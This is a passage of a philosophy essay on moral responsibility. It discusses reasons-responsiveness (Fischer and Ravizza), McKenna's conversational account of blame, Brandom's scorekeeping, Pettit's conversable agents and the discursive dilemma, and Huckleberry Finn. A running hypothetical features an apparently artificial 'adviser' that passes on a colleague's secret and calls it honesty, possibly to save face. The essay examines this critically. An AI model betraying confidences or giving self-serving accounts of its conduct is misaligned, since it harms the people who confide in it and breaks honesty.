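To exclude him, Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness into receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is acting on the reasons one has recognised. They require regular receptivity. As Todd and Tognazzini state it, there must be possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and these situations must form an understandable pattern. In their example, a person buys a concert ticket for $50 but would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient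 reason not to buy it. If he would not have recognised a price of $6 million as one, his mechanism begins to look mysterious. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that, unless he could tell some story that made sense of this, he is not responsible even for buying the ticket at $50.

Fischer and Ravizza imagine this story coming out in an interview after the act. A questioner could ask the buyer about one price after another, and the killer about pleas, policemen and forecasts. The interview is hypothetical, so the agent only has to be disposed to give answers that make the pattern understandable.

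Some of the reasons in the pattern must also be moral ones. A burglar might call off a job if the alarm were new, the haul small or the likely sentence long. This pattern is sane, but if he never saw other people's fear and loss as reasons, he would not meet the condition. It is less obvious that meeting it requires moral concepts. A small child may see that hitting her sister would hurt, and that this counts against hitting her, before she can think that it would be wrong. Other moral reasons are harder to recognise without the concept. For example, it is hard to see how anyone could treat a colleague's having spoken in confidence as a reason for silence without some grasp of what a confidence is. An argument from Fischer and Ravizza's condition to the sustained-use requirement therefore needs a further premise about which moral reasons an agent must be able to recognise.

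### Why acting on reasons needs less of a pattern

Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity than receptivity. A mechanism is reactive enough if there is one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. They justify this by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

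This asymmetry fits a familiar kind of wrongdoing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matilda is waltzing at a dance when she hears that her mother has had a serious accident and needs her help. She knows she ought to go, but she stays because she is having too much fun. We blame her because she recognised the reason and ignored it. If we held people responsible only when they reliably act on the reasons they recognise, we would excuse the weak-willed and the callous. Failing to recognise a reason is different, since it may leave the agent with nothing to act on.

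Alfred Mele objected that a single reaction is not enough to show that someone is responsible. In his example, Fred has such severe agoraphobia that he has not left his house in ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding. He would have left if the house had been on fire, because he fears fire even more. He therefore meets the condition of weak reactivity, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that he is responsible for staying at home.

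Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but deny that this makes him blameworthy. People can, for instance, be responsible for morally neutral acts, which nobody blames them for. They think Fred is importantly different from someone whose brain another person is controlling, because his fear is strong but not irresistible. They would not be inclined to blame him, and they say the drastic incentive he needed could help explain why.

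The reply is a large concession, because if Fred is not to blame because only a fire would have moved him, then blame depends on how readily a person acts on reasons, and one remote situation doesn't show that. Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of addiction adds to the difficulty. They consider Brown, who is addicted to a drug called Plezu and would react differently only if a strong reason gave him considerably more energy or focus. They say a different mechanism would then be at work, so this reaction would not show that his usual mechanism can react. Michael McKenna asks why it could not be the same mechanism, with a capacity to react only to strong reasons. It is also unclear why Fischer and Ravizza should treat Fred differently from Brown, since a raging fire would presumably give Fred more energy and focus too.

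McKenna raises another problem, which arises if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In the nearest possible situation where Matilda has the same reason to leave the dance, she ignores it again. Her ability to react is shown only by how she would respond to other reasons, such as a large enough bribe, yet we blame her for ignoring her mother. To infer that she could have reacted to her mother because she would react to a bribe, Fischer and Ravizza need the claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that someone who can react to one reason to act differently can react to any. Critics have widely rejected that claim.

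Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, says he could accept a stronger condition, on which reactions in extreme situations would not necessarily be enough. This would bring reactivity closer to receptivity, since an agent would have to be able to act on reasons in a range of fairly ordinary situations. The condition would still concern possible situations rather than a series of past ones.

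### Blind spots

Todd and Tognazzini raise a separate problem for receptivity with the case of Tony, who slaps you across the face to amuse a friend. Tony recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognise yours as a reason not to slap you. It seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. But he is receptive to so many other reasons that his mechanism may well be regular enough to meet Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity requirement.

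They could reply that such an odd gap makes Tony's pattern incoherent. But then he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he can see that her pain counts against slapping her. So the theory is wrong about one slap or the other.

Clara's treatment of her brother may be a more ordinary case of the same thing. She recognises humiliation as a reason against acting when the victim is a colleague or a stranger, but may be unable to when the victim is her brother. Whether we should blame her seems to depend on whether she can't recognise the reason in his case or avoids thinking about it because that is convenient.

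Todd and Tognazzini consider the suggestion that nobody could be blind to one reason while recognising others of the same type. They imagine a friend who admits that he should have kept a promise to Jim, but says he can't see why promising Jill something was any reason to do it. The natural response is that he can see it and is being obstinate, or that he was mistaken or lying about Jim. They find the suggestion appealing but insufficient, because an agent might be blind to a whole type of reason, such as reasons to do with pain, and recognise every other type.

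Their own solution is to require that the agent, besides having a regular pattern of receptivity, be able to recognise the actual reason against the act. This means that there must be a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it. In Clara's case, the condition concerns one joke and one brother, so she would not be blameworthy for the joke if she was incapable of seeing what was wrong with it, however many good judgements she has made about other people.

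### Owning the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, and this requirement brings the agent's past into their theory. In *Replies* they discuss Judith, who has always been peaceful. Without her knowledge, scientists implant in her a very strong but not irresistible desire to be violent, and she attacks a friend. She would have held back if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, and the implanted mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza still think she is not responsible for the attack, because the mechanism isn't her own.

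They think agents make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it. As Fischer restates the view, this involves three conditions. The agent must see that her choices have effects in the world. She must accept that she is a fair target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude because of how she acts. And this view of herself must be based appropriately on her evidence. Children usually acquire these beliefs gradually, during their moral education.

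Other philosophers doubt that an implanted mechanism rules out responsibility. Michael Bratman said of a similar case that a surgeon who implants a strongly responsive set of desires may have done something wrong and still have created a responsible agent. Frankfurt rejected the appeal to history altogether. He held that if manipulators give a person a new character, that person is responsible for the conduct it leads to, because responsibility, like weight, depends only on how a thing is now. Fischer and Ravizza think it is more like sunburn, since the same red skin would not be sunburn if something other than the sun had caused it. They support this with cases of drunkenness, in which two people may be equally out of control but only one is responsible, because of how they got into that state.

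If Fischer and Ravizza are right, present responsiveness is not enough for responsibility, and an agent created a moment ago would apparently not be responsible. This gives some support to the constitutive reading, on which an agent's record is part of what makes it responsible. But the history they require is not a record of competent moral judgement. A teenager could come to see herself as a fair target of resentment mainly by behaving badly and being criticised for it. The process can also be short. Fischer and Ravizza say that someone with an implanted mechanism could take responsibility for it later, "perhaps even soon after the surgery", for instance by learning what had happened and accepting the result.

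The condition about resentment is the only one of the three with moral content, and Fischer is willing to give it up. Mele challenged him with the case of Phil, a reflective philosopher who has concluded that nobody is ever morally responsible. Phil does not regard himself as a fair target of resentment, so he is not responsible under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, although he deliberates and cares about other people as much as anyone does. Andrew Eshleman similarly objects that people are often guilty partly because they refuse to see themselves as the source of a harm. Without the resentment condition, an agent would only have to learn from its history that its choices make a difference, which a chess player could learn from playing chess.

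### Wallace's powers of reflective self-control

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace asks when it would be fair to hold someone responsible, and uses the answer to work out what a responsible person must be like. Beglin (2018) explains in *Taking Each Other Seriously* that for Wallace, resentment, indignation and guilt all involve holding people to obligations. A responsible agent is therefore someone whom others can reasonably hold to obligations. Such an agent needs what Wallace calls "general powers of reflective self-control" (quoted in First Things' *Feeling Good*). These are the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to govern one's conduct by them.

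These powers correspond roughly to receptivity and reactivity, but Wallace attributes them to the person, so he does not have to identify the mechanism behind each act. Fischer and Ravizza do, and they admit they have no worked-out theory of when two mechanisms are the same. Wallace also makes moral reasons central, whereas Fischer and Ravizza require only that some of the reasons be moral. And because Wallace speaks of applying moral reasons as well as grasping them, his view is closer to the idea that a responsible agent must be able to use moral concepts.

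This requirement is still about abilities, which a person can have without a track record. A woman who passed her driving test this morning has no record as a qualified driver, but the police can fairly fine her for speeding on her first trip alone. The fine is fair because she can read the signs and control the car. Similarly, it can be fair to blame someone for the first confidence she ever breaks.

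A general power to apply moral reasons may not be enough, though, because Clara could have it and still be unable to apply them to her brother. If the power is required because blame would be unfair without it, it seems that she must have been able to see the reason against this particular joke. Wallace's appeal to fairness therefore supports the condition that Todd and Tognazzini want to add.

### Whether the pattern has to be actual

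Fischer and Ravizza's pattern consists of possible responses. The ticket buyer is never actually asked to pay $5 million, and nobody interviews him. Fischer describes responsiveness as a dispositional property of what actually happened, and says that other possible situations matter only because they help to specify it. So the theory supports the capacity reading of the sustained-use requirement but not, on its own, the constitutive one. The killer's problem is what he would do, and having lived a long life without killing anyone before today would not change that.

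The same is true of an account that doesn't appeal to merely possible responses. Carolina Sartorio argues that the actual causes of an act include more than philosophers have supposed, such as the absence of certain reasons. On this view, Clara told the secret partly because nobody begged her not to. Her responsiveness then depends entirely on what actually happened, but only on the causes of this one act, not on her earlier judgements.

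A defender of the constitutive reading could propose testing instead how a mechanism behaves in the actual world over time, especially whether it changes in response to criticism. This test has some merit, since a person who had heard a thousand reproaches without ever adjusting her conduct would be a poor candidate for further reproach. But the test can't be applied to an agent whom nobody has yet criticised unless we consider how she would respond, which makes it a test of her capacity again.

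### How many lapses a capacity survives

The adviser in the earlier example recognised that passing on one colleague's secret would be a betrayal, then passed on another's ten exchanges later and called it honesty. If a capacity for recognising moral reasons has to be regular, one such lapse may be too many. Fischer and Ravizza write that "Everyone makes some mistakes", and they treat the degree of regularity required as a matter of judgement rather than setting a figure.

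A flawless record would be the wrong standard, because even a reliable adviser is almost certain to make a mistake eventually. If an adviser recognises a breach of confidence 19 times out of 20, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten cases is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. In a hundred cases it is more than 99 per cent, even though the adviser's ability has not changed. If moral responsibility required perfect use of moral concepts over a long series of cases, nearly everyone who had faced such a series would be exempt from it.

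The rate of error does not settle the matter either. Suppose two advisers each misjudge one confidence in twenty. One errs when requests are long or badly worded, which suggests an imperfect grasp of confidences in general. The other errs only about temporary staff, whose secrets it never regards as worth keeping. It has an excellent grasp of confidences except where temporary staff are concerned, a gap like Tony's or Clara's. Whether others can blame it for exposing a temp's secret depends on whether it was able to see the temp's trust as a reason.

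It also matters whether the adviser failed to recognise moral reasons or failed to act on them. If it knew that the second disclosure was a betrayal and called it honesty to save face, its receptivity was intact. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, it could do this fifty times and remain responsible, as long as there was some possible situation in which it would have held back. That seems right for a hypocrite who would have kept quiet at the slightest risk of discovery. It seems less right if, as in Fred's case, only a catastrophe would have stopped the adviser. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires much stronger responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza's theory demands. On such a view, repeated failures to act on recognised reasons could also be evidence that the agent lacks the control needed for responsibility.

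A lapse doesn't show that the capacity was missing, even at that moment. Michael Smith, who explains rational capacities in terms of a "raft of possibilities", would ask what the adviser would have done in a range of similar situations with the same underlying structure working normally. If the adviser would have recognised the betrayal in most of them, it was able to recognise it in this one but failed to. Most people who do wrong through carelessness are in the same position, and others generally blame them.

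After a single lapse, the adviser is in much the same position as the friend who saw the point of his promise to Jim but denied it for Jill. The two secrets do not differ in any relevant way, so the adviser's verdict on the first is some reason to think it could have seen what was wrong with telling the second. Further lapses would weaken this presumption, particularly if the adviser had nothing to gain from them and could not explain intelligibly why it protected some secrets and not others. After enough lapses, it would be more reasonable to conclude that the adviser got the first case right by luck.

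## Must moral commitments carry over from one exchange to the next?

Counting the adviser's lapses treats its verdicts as evidence of an ability. The colleague whose secret it passed on might instead complain that it ignored what it had said before. Ten exchanges earlier, it had said that telling a secret like his would be a betrayal. His complaint is about a commitment, a claim or undertaking that others can later hold an agent to and that the agent must then defend, keep or withdraw. If an agent's commitments expired at the end of every conversation, nobody could hold it to anything for long. This is the best argument that the sustained-use requirement concerns time and not just breadth across cases.

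### Blame as a reply

In *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), McKenna compares holding someone responsible to taking part in a conversation. Listeners respond to what a speaker's words mean, and McKenna thinks acts have a similar kind of meaning, which he calls agent meaning. It depends on the quality of the agent's will, that is, how much regard the agent shows for other people and for moral considerations.

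In *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value* (2019), McKenna describes the exchange in three stages, using the example of two friends who meet for coffee. Leslie makes a remark about Hispanic people that Daphne considers racist. This remark is the first stage, the moral contribution. Daphne would normally invite Leslie to lunch with a friend of theirs who is Hispanic, but this time she doesn't. Her coldness is a reply, which McKenna calls moral address, and it means something only because they usually have lunch together. Leslie can then give a moral account of herself. She might apologise, explain that Daphne misheard her, or say defiantly that she meant it, which would still continue the conversation. Punishment, if there is any, comes later and is a response to this account as well as to the original act.

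In *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility*, a review of McKenna's book, Russell (2017) explains that such a dialogue requires competence at all three stages. Just as a competent speaker has to understand how listeners will take her words, a responsible agent has to understand how others will take her acts. McKenna therefore thinks that a fully responsible agent must be able to hold people responsible, including herself. *Moral Accountability* similarly holds that an accountable person must be a moral interlocutor, someone who is alert to moral reasons and can discuss them with others.

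Someone could easily turn this into a requirement that commitments last, although McKenna doesn't. Leslie can apologise only if she treats the remark she made some days ago as hers. Her apology is also a new commitment. If she cheerfully repeated the remark the following week and saw no connection with her apology, Daphne would start to doubt that she had really apologised. An agent that could produce a suitable sentence at each stage, but never connected the stages, would not be taking part in the conversation.

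### Wrongdoers who never reply

Much blame never reaches the person blamed. Brink and Nelkin (2024) object that communicative accounts of blame deal badly with private blame, which is never expressed. In other cases the wrongdoer cannot reply. A woman might learn from old letters that her late father hid a sister from her, and blame him for it.

According to Russell, McKenna handles such cases by asking how the blamer would respond to the wrongdoer, and converse with him, if they were together. This seems a reasonable answer, but it weakens the case for a requirement about time. If the daughter's blame is appropriate because of a conversation that she and her father could have had, he needed only to be the kind of person who could have taken part in it, whether or not he ever did.

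Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, answers differently, by distinguishing a message from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is still in its owner's garage. Macnamara thinks resentment is also a message, even when no one expresses it. It is meant for the wrongdoer, and is meant to elicit a sincere acknowledgement of fault, typically guilt followed by an apology. Someone who can't feel guilt can't give that response, and so is not eligible for blame, just as a man who can't make a promise is not eligible to be a groom.

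Russell's more basic objection is that victims of serious wrongs often don't want to talk to the wrongdoer. They may want other people to affirm that the act was wrong, or just want to vent. He thinks there is a good case for treating blame addressed to third parties as primary, at least in grave cases. Wang, in *The Communication Argument and the Pluralist Challenge*, argues that if blame has several aims, it is hard to infer from one of them what every responsible agent must be able to do. If villagers condemn a fraudster to reassure his victims, their condemnation has a point even if he can't follow a moral conversation.

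Wang thinks the most promising solution is to make the abilities that responsibility requires depend on the function of blame in a particular context. The ability to sustain an exchange might then matter a great deal between friends or colleagues, who hope to keep dealing with each other, and much less between strangers. The adviser is closer to a colleague, since people keep returning to it and confide in it partly because of what it has said before.

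### Keeping score

McKenna explains why a responsible agent should be able to answer for an act, but says less about how one claim bears on another. The philosopher Robert Brandom explains this in more detail. As Brandom (2018) summarises his view, to claim something is to commit oneself to it, and others can always ask what entitles one to that commitment. Understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to make it, and which other claims are incompatible with it. In what Brandom calls "scorekeeping", each person in a conversation keeps track of everyone's commitments and entitlements, and updates this record whenever someone speaks.

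Suppose the first colleague is called Maya and the second Tom. The adviser says that passing on Maya's secret would be a betrayal, because she spoke in confidence, has a lot to lose and hasn't given permission. A scorekeeper can add more than this claim to the adviser's score, because anyone who gives those reasons is also committed to thinking that they would count in the same way for anyone else in Maya's position. Tom is in that position, so when the adviser passes on his secret and calls this honesty, it seems to contradict a commitment already on its score.

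The two verdicts may not contradict each other, since a disclosure can be both truthful and a betrayal. They conflict only if the adviser means by "honesty" that it did not betray Tom. If it does, then on Brandom's view it has lost its entitlement to both claims, because commitment to either of two incompatible claims removes entitlement to the other. It can regain entitlement by admitting that it betrayed Tom, withdrawing what it said about Maya, or finding a relevant difference between the two cases. Here there is no such difference, so it has to give up one of the verdicts.

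The adviser's fault may then lie less in its second judgement than in its failure to reconcile that judgement with the first, which nobody could detect by examining either judgement alone. Suppose the order were reversed. The adviser passes on Tom's secret and calls this honesty, then ten exchanges later keeps Maya's and says that telling it would be a betrayal. Its latest judgement is now correct, and anyone who heard only that exchange would find nothing wrong with it. But Tom would have good reason to object if the adviser did not see that, by the same standard, it had betrayed him.

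Two speakers can make incompatible claims without either being inconsistent, as when one adviser calls a disclosure honest and another calls it a betrayal. Graves points out that, for Brandom, treating two claims as incompatible involves the idea of one performer who is responsible for both. On this view, anyone who makes a new judgement must fit it together with their earlier commitments and drop any that conflict. According to Graves, Brandom thinks that doing so "produces, sustains, and develops" a unified self.

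This could support an argument for the constitutive reading. If reconciling one's commitments is what makes one a single agent over time, then something that never reconciled them would not be a single agent, and there would be nobody to blame for its inconsistency. But this argument proves less than it seems to, because the obligation to reconcile two claims applies as soon as someone has made both, even if she has not yet reconciled anything. If the obligation bound only agents that had already begun to meet it, anyone could escape it by never starting.

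A more modest argument rests on particular moral concepts. Someone who promises on Monday to do something on Friday is supposed to do it even if she would by then prefer to do something else. Keeping a confidence works the same way. If she said "I promise" with great feeling but thought the words had no bearing on what she should do on Friday, she would not understand what a promise is. Understanding at least some moral concepts therefore requires understanding that commitments carry over. But someone can fully understand this when she makes her first promise, before she has kept or broken one.

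### Changing one's mind and drifting

Commitments that carried over no matter what would be just as bad. A person who refused to reconsider any of her first opinions would be consistent, but she would not be responding to reasons. So we need to distinguish the adviser's conduct from an ordinary change of mind.

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit considers which excuses people give up when they speak. Suppose Clara says, "As far as I can tell, I intend to go to the party, but I may be wrong about myself." She is reporting her intention much as she might report someone else's. If she stays at home, she can say that she changed her mind or that she misread her intention. If she says only "I intend to go", she avows the intention. She presents herself as having made up her mind, so she can't plausibly say afterwards that she was mistaken about her intention, though she can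 still say that she changed her mind. If she promises to go, she gives up both excuses.

Pettit thinks people give up these excuses because it makes their words more credible. Others are more willing to rely on Clara if she stands to lose something by letting them down. She can still offer other excuses, such as a broken leg.

The adviser avowed its view about Maya's secret, rather than reporting that it seemed inclined, at the moment, to call such disclosures betrayals. It therefore can't excuse what it did to Tom by saying that it must have been wrong about its own opinion. It could say that it changed its mind, but then others can ask why. New evidence or a consideration it had previously missed could explain the change, but in this case there was neither.

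Someone who has really changed her mind can usually apply her new view to her own past. Suppose a manager comes to think that confidentiality at work mostly protects bullies, and stops keeping secrets about misconduct. If she has thought this through, she will conclude that she was wrong to keep quiet last year, and may apologise to the people who suffered because of it. She will also warn her colleagues before they confide in her again. A manager whose standards merely slip a little with each awkward conversation does none of this, and would be surprised to hear what she used to say.

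Drift can improve a person's moral views. A man might grow up disapproving of divorce and find at fifty that he no longer does, without ever having considered an argument about it. His new view may be correct, but he did not reach it by exercising competence with moral concepts. Still, it would be harsh to say that he lacks such competence, because nearly everyone drifts about something. More depends on how he responds when his sister reminds him that he once refused to attend her second wedding. He might admit that he was wrong, or try to explain why her case was different. If he saw nothing that needed an answer, there would be more reason to doubt that he had ever been committed to either view.

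This makes the requirement less demanding than it first appears. A competent agent has to recognise a conflict between its commitments when someone points it out, and treat it as something to resolve. It does not have to notice every conflict unaided, since other people also keep track of its commitments.

### Agents that can speak for themselves

Pettit uses this account of commitment in an argument about who is fit to be held responsible. He begins with a small robot that sets fallen bottles upright. He counts the robot as an agent because it has a purpose, forms representations of its surroundings and acts on them fairly reliably. Others can only interpret the robot, whereas people can also speak for themselves. Pettit calls an agent conversable if it understands words as others do, can form its attitudes in light of reasons, and can use words to commit itself.

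In the simplest case, holding such an agent responsible means expecting it to live up to its words. If it fails without an excuse, others may doubt that it can understand and honour what it says, or they may assume that it can and rebuke it. Tom has these two options with the adviser.

Pettit argues that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible because they face choices that matter, can judge the options by shared standards, and can act as those judgements require because the judgements require it.

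An agent can have a moral commitment without having said anything in advance. Pettit thinks people expect one another not to lie or use violence, and that everyone knows this. If someone could reject this expectation but stays silent, her silence commits her to it. So a newcomer to a village can be to blame for hitting someone on her first evening, even if she has never discussed violence with anyone there.

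Time has a larger role in Pettit's explanation of how people acquire moral concepts. In the lecture *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, Pettit imagines someone who avows a desire and invites others to rely on it. Later an impulse distracts her, and she no longer feels like doing what she said she would, though her reasons are the same and she hasn't changed her mind. She can now think of herself as failing to live up to the desire she avowed. Pettit argues that this gives her the idea that something can be desirable even when she does not desire it. On this account, a creature whose commitments never outlasted its impulses would have no occasion to develop that idea.

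Pettit extends this approach in *When Minds Converse* (2024), which tries to explain human abilities such as judgement, reasoning and holding one another to values as results of the pressures of conversation. In his review of the book, *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, O'Madagain (2026) describes an experiment he ran with colleagues. They gave children two conflicting pieces of evidence, one after the other, about where a marble was. Three-year-olds tended to ignore the first piece and go by the second. But they were significantly more likely to check again when another child's choice contradicted their own. This fits Pettit's idea that disagreement with others teaches people to deal with conflicts in their own views.

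Great apes, by contrast, checked again more often than the three-year-olds did when their own evidence conflicted, and largely ignored a partner who chose differently. O'Madagain concludes that there may be more than one way to develop sensitivity to evidence. The experiment involved choices about marbles rather than moral judgments, but it is a reason for caution about claims that only conversation could teach an agent to reconcile its current views with its earlier ones. Even if Pettit is right about how humans acquired moral concepts, other agents might acquire them differently.

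### From persons to corporations

Pettit thinks corporations are conversable too. They have purposes, and their spokespersons can commit them. If a company's officers sign an agreement to repay a loan, disgruntled shareholders can't get out of it by claiming that the officers misread the company's intentions, because their signing settled what the company intended. Pettit concludes that companies are fit to be held responsible for what they do, for example when they hide a fatal flaw in the cars they make. He adds that individual employees may be responsible as well.

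Pettit imagines a company replying that it cannot judge whether hiding the flaw was wrong. He says this would be a performative contradiction, because the company would need the concept of wrong to make the claim. This is not quite convincing, because a person can truthfully say that she doesn't know what "usury" means, and a company could say through its spokesperson that it cannot tell what people mean when they call its conduct wrong. The reply would be hard to believe, but only because companies regularly make moral claims on other occasions, such as when they complain that a supplier has cheated them.

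A company might say instead that it can make moral judgements but lacks the means to ensure that its employees follow them. Pettit answers that it could set up a system for monitoring them, and that if it can give itself the capacity to act on its judgements, it already has that capacity. This seems too quick, since someone who could learn Portuguese cannot yet speak it. But Pettit allows that the company might need more time, and that this could excuse its first or second failure, though it would have no excuse "over the longer haul". A series of occasions therefore affects responsibility because the company loses its excuse once it has had enough time to put things right, not because a record of good judgements makes it a responsible agent, as the constitutive reading says.

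### Three votes in three months

A group can also contradict itself when none of its members has changed their mind or made a mistake in reasoning. Suppose a tenant complains that a housing association promised to mend her roof before winter and didn't do it properly. The association's ethics committee has three members, Ada, Bruno and Dina. They vote in January on whether the association made the promise, in February on whether, if it did, it broke the promise, and in March on whether it wronged the tenant. They all agree that it wronged her if and only if it made the promise and broke it.

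| | January: did it make the promise? | February: if so, did it break it? | March: did it wrong her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | No | No |
| Bruno | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dina | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ada thinks the repair was good enough, and Dina thinks nobody promised anything, so each of them consistently votes that the association did no wrong. Bruno's votes are consistent too. But the committee has now told the tenant that the association made her a promise, broke it, and did not wrong her. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle legal theorists had noticed about courts with several judges.

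Such results need not be rare. The first two questions have four possible combinations of answers. If each of the three members is equally likely to hold any of them, independently of the others, their views can combine in 4³ = 64 equally likely ways. The contradiction arises only in the six where one member has Ada's views, one has Bruno's and one has Dina's. The chance is therefore 6/64, or about 9 per cent, and it approaches 25 per cent for very large committees.

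The contradiction does not depend on the gap between votes, since the committee would have reached the same three answers in a single evening. But the gap makes the contradiction easier to overlook and harder to correct. By March, the tenant may have hired a lawyer because of what the committee said in January.

Pettit argues that the members can't solve the problem by majority voting or any similarly mechanical rule, and that they need some way of noticing and correcting inconsistencies. The simplest is what he and Christian List call the straw-vote procedure. After each vote, the members check whether the result is consistent with what the group has already endorsed, and look for a compromise if it isn't. In March, the committee could accept that the association wronged the tenant, although only Bruno believes this. Or it could go back on its answer about the promise or the repair, in which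 case it should tell the tenant and explain why.

If the committee let its earlier votes stand and made the last one conform to them, the outcome would depend on the order of the questions. Had it first voted that the association did no wrong, and then that it made a promise, it would have had to conclude that the association kept the promise, although two of the three members think the repair fell short. So the members need more than consistency with their past votes. They also need a reason for keeping some commitments and giving up others, such as new evidence about what the association's manager told the tenant.

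The adviser could also restore consistency by withdrawing its verdict about Maya and declaring that no disclosure is ever a betrayal. Its score would then contain no contradictions, but it would have given up the judgement it should have kept.

Pettit thinks the need for such corrections shows that a group can have a mind of its own, since its view on a question may differ from the view of most of its members. To carry its commitments forward, the committee needs minutes, someone to read them before each vote, and the authority to reopen a question. A new committee could have all of this in its rules before its first vote, so even a group can have the ability to carry commitments forward before it has any record of doing so.

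### Being accountable and being called to account

Someone could accept most of this and still deny that it bears on whether an agent is responsible. On this view, McKenna, Brandom and Pettit describe how people hold one another to account, and whether an agent can take part in that process is a separate question from whether it was to blame for what it did. Macnamara similarly warns that many things can make it inappropriate to blame someone, so an ability that appropriate blame requires may have nothing to do with responsible agency. Russell also distinguishes being justified in blaming someone from being justified in expressing that blame.

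McKenna would resist separating being responsible from holding responsible so sharply, because he thinks neither is more basic than the other. The separation is also less plausible for accountability than for other kinds of responsibility, given Watson's point that making a moral demand of someone presumes that they can understand it.

But the reply succeeds against any view that requires the exchange to continue. If Leslie had died on her way home from the café, she could not have apologized to Daphne, but she would have been just as much to blame for the remark. Similarly, the letter-reader's destruction made no difference to whether it was to blame for telling the secret.

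Treating the reconciliation of commitments as a condition of being responsible raises a further problem. Tom complained that the adviser owed him consistency, or at least an explanation. An agent can owe either of these only if others can already hold it to its words. If failing to reconcile its verdicts exempted the adviser from responsibility, Tom would have nothing to reproach it for.

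## Can an agent be responsible while lacking or misusing moral concepts?

Tom's reproach makes sense only if the adviser could understand what a betrayal is. Some philosophers think such understanding matters much less to responsibility than the arguments about reasons and conversation suggest. They describe people who seem to deserve praise for acts they believe are wrong, and others who seem to deserve blame although they cannot see what is wrong with their conduct. If such people are responsible, an agent may not need to be competent with moral concepts at all, let alone over a long series of judgements.

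### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck knows regards helping a slave escape as stealing, and he can't see what Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has done to deserve the loss. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to report him. When the chance comes, he can't bring himself to do it. He thinks this is weakness and concludes that he might as well stay a bad boy.

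Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, calls Huck's case "inverse akrasia". Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement, and people usually do something worse as a result, but Huck does something better. On Arpaly's view, people deserve praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't believe that those reasons are moral ones or that the act is right. She therefore thinks Huck can deserve praise.

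A person can also want to do the right thing, judge the act correctly, and still deserve no praise for acting on that judgment. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who thinks that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would like to kill Tamara, and refrains only because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron correctly judges that killing her would be wrong, and he acts on that judgment. But he deserves no praise, because her being Jewish is not what makes killing her wrong.

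Whether Huck deserves praise depends on why he couldn't turn Jim in. If it was a reflex of sympathy, he did the right thing by accident. Jonathan Bennett reads the story in much this way, with Huck as a soft-hearted boy who can't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly prefers a reading on which Huck's time with Jim has gradually led him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never states this conclusion to himself. At one point he is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. On this reading, Huck helps Jim because Jim is a person, which is a moral reason whether or not Huck recognises it as one.

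Arpaly adds that people deserve more praise the deeper the concern that moves them. She compares Huck with Joseph Goebbels, whose diaries record attacks of compassion for the victims of the Nazi regime. Goebbels regarded these attacks as weakness and easily overcame them. If he had been too tired to resist one evening and had let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, he would have deserved very little credit. Even if his reason had been the same as Huck's, it would have moved him only because he was exhausted.

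A long record can be a sign of deep concern, as with Arpaly's example of Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. But she thinks his attendance is only evidence of his devotion, and could equally come from a blind work ethic. Another teacher, indifferent to his students until a novel changed his outlook a few months ago, might now be just as devoted. People would reasonably wait to see whether the change lasted, but Arpaly calls the test of time "a mere test for the depth of a concern, and an imperfect one". Her view is close to the evidential reading of the sustained-use requirement, although she is discussing concern rather than the use of concepts.

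### What Huck gets right

If others had questioned Huck Finn about runaway slaves for a year, he would have given the same wrong answer every time. So if competence with moral concepts means giving correct verdicts, Huck lacks it on slavery, even though he deserves praise for helping Jim escape.

However, Huck does have moral concepts. He knows that stealing is wrong and that one should be loyal to friends, and he worries about what he owes Miss Watson. His mistake is to accept that a person can be property. Given that premise, he applies the concept of theft competently when he concludes that helping Jim is stealing. Semler holds that moral agents need some sense of what falls within morality but not a correct moral theory, and Huck easily meets that standard.

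A defender of the concept condition can go further and argue that Huck's conduct shows a better grasp of the concept of wrong than his verdicts do. People have this concept partly to pick out acts that treat others as if they didn't matter. Turning Jim in would be such an act, and Huck responds to this even though he doesn't call it wrong. His apology to Jim also uses moral concepts, since it is hard to apologise to someone without some idea of having wronged him.

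The reply is convincing about Huck, but if responding to the right reasons counts as using a moral concept, then competence no longer requires correct verdicts, and a list of an agent's moral judgements may be a poor guide to its competence. The reply also risks making the condition trivial. A dog that comes to comfort a crying child responds to her distress, but few people would say that it has the concept of wrong. Huck differs from the dog because his response is connected to much more. He takes account of what Jim knows and hopes for, and can feel that he has let Jim down.

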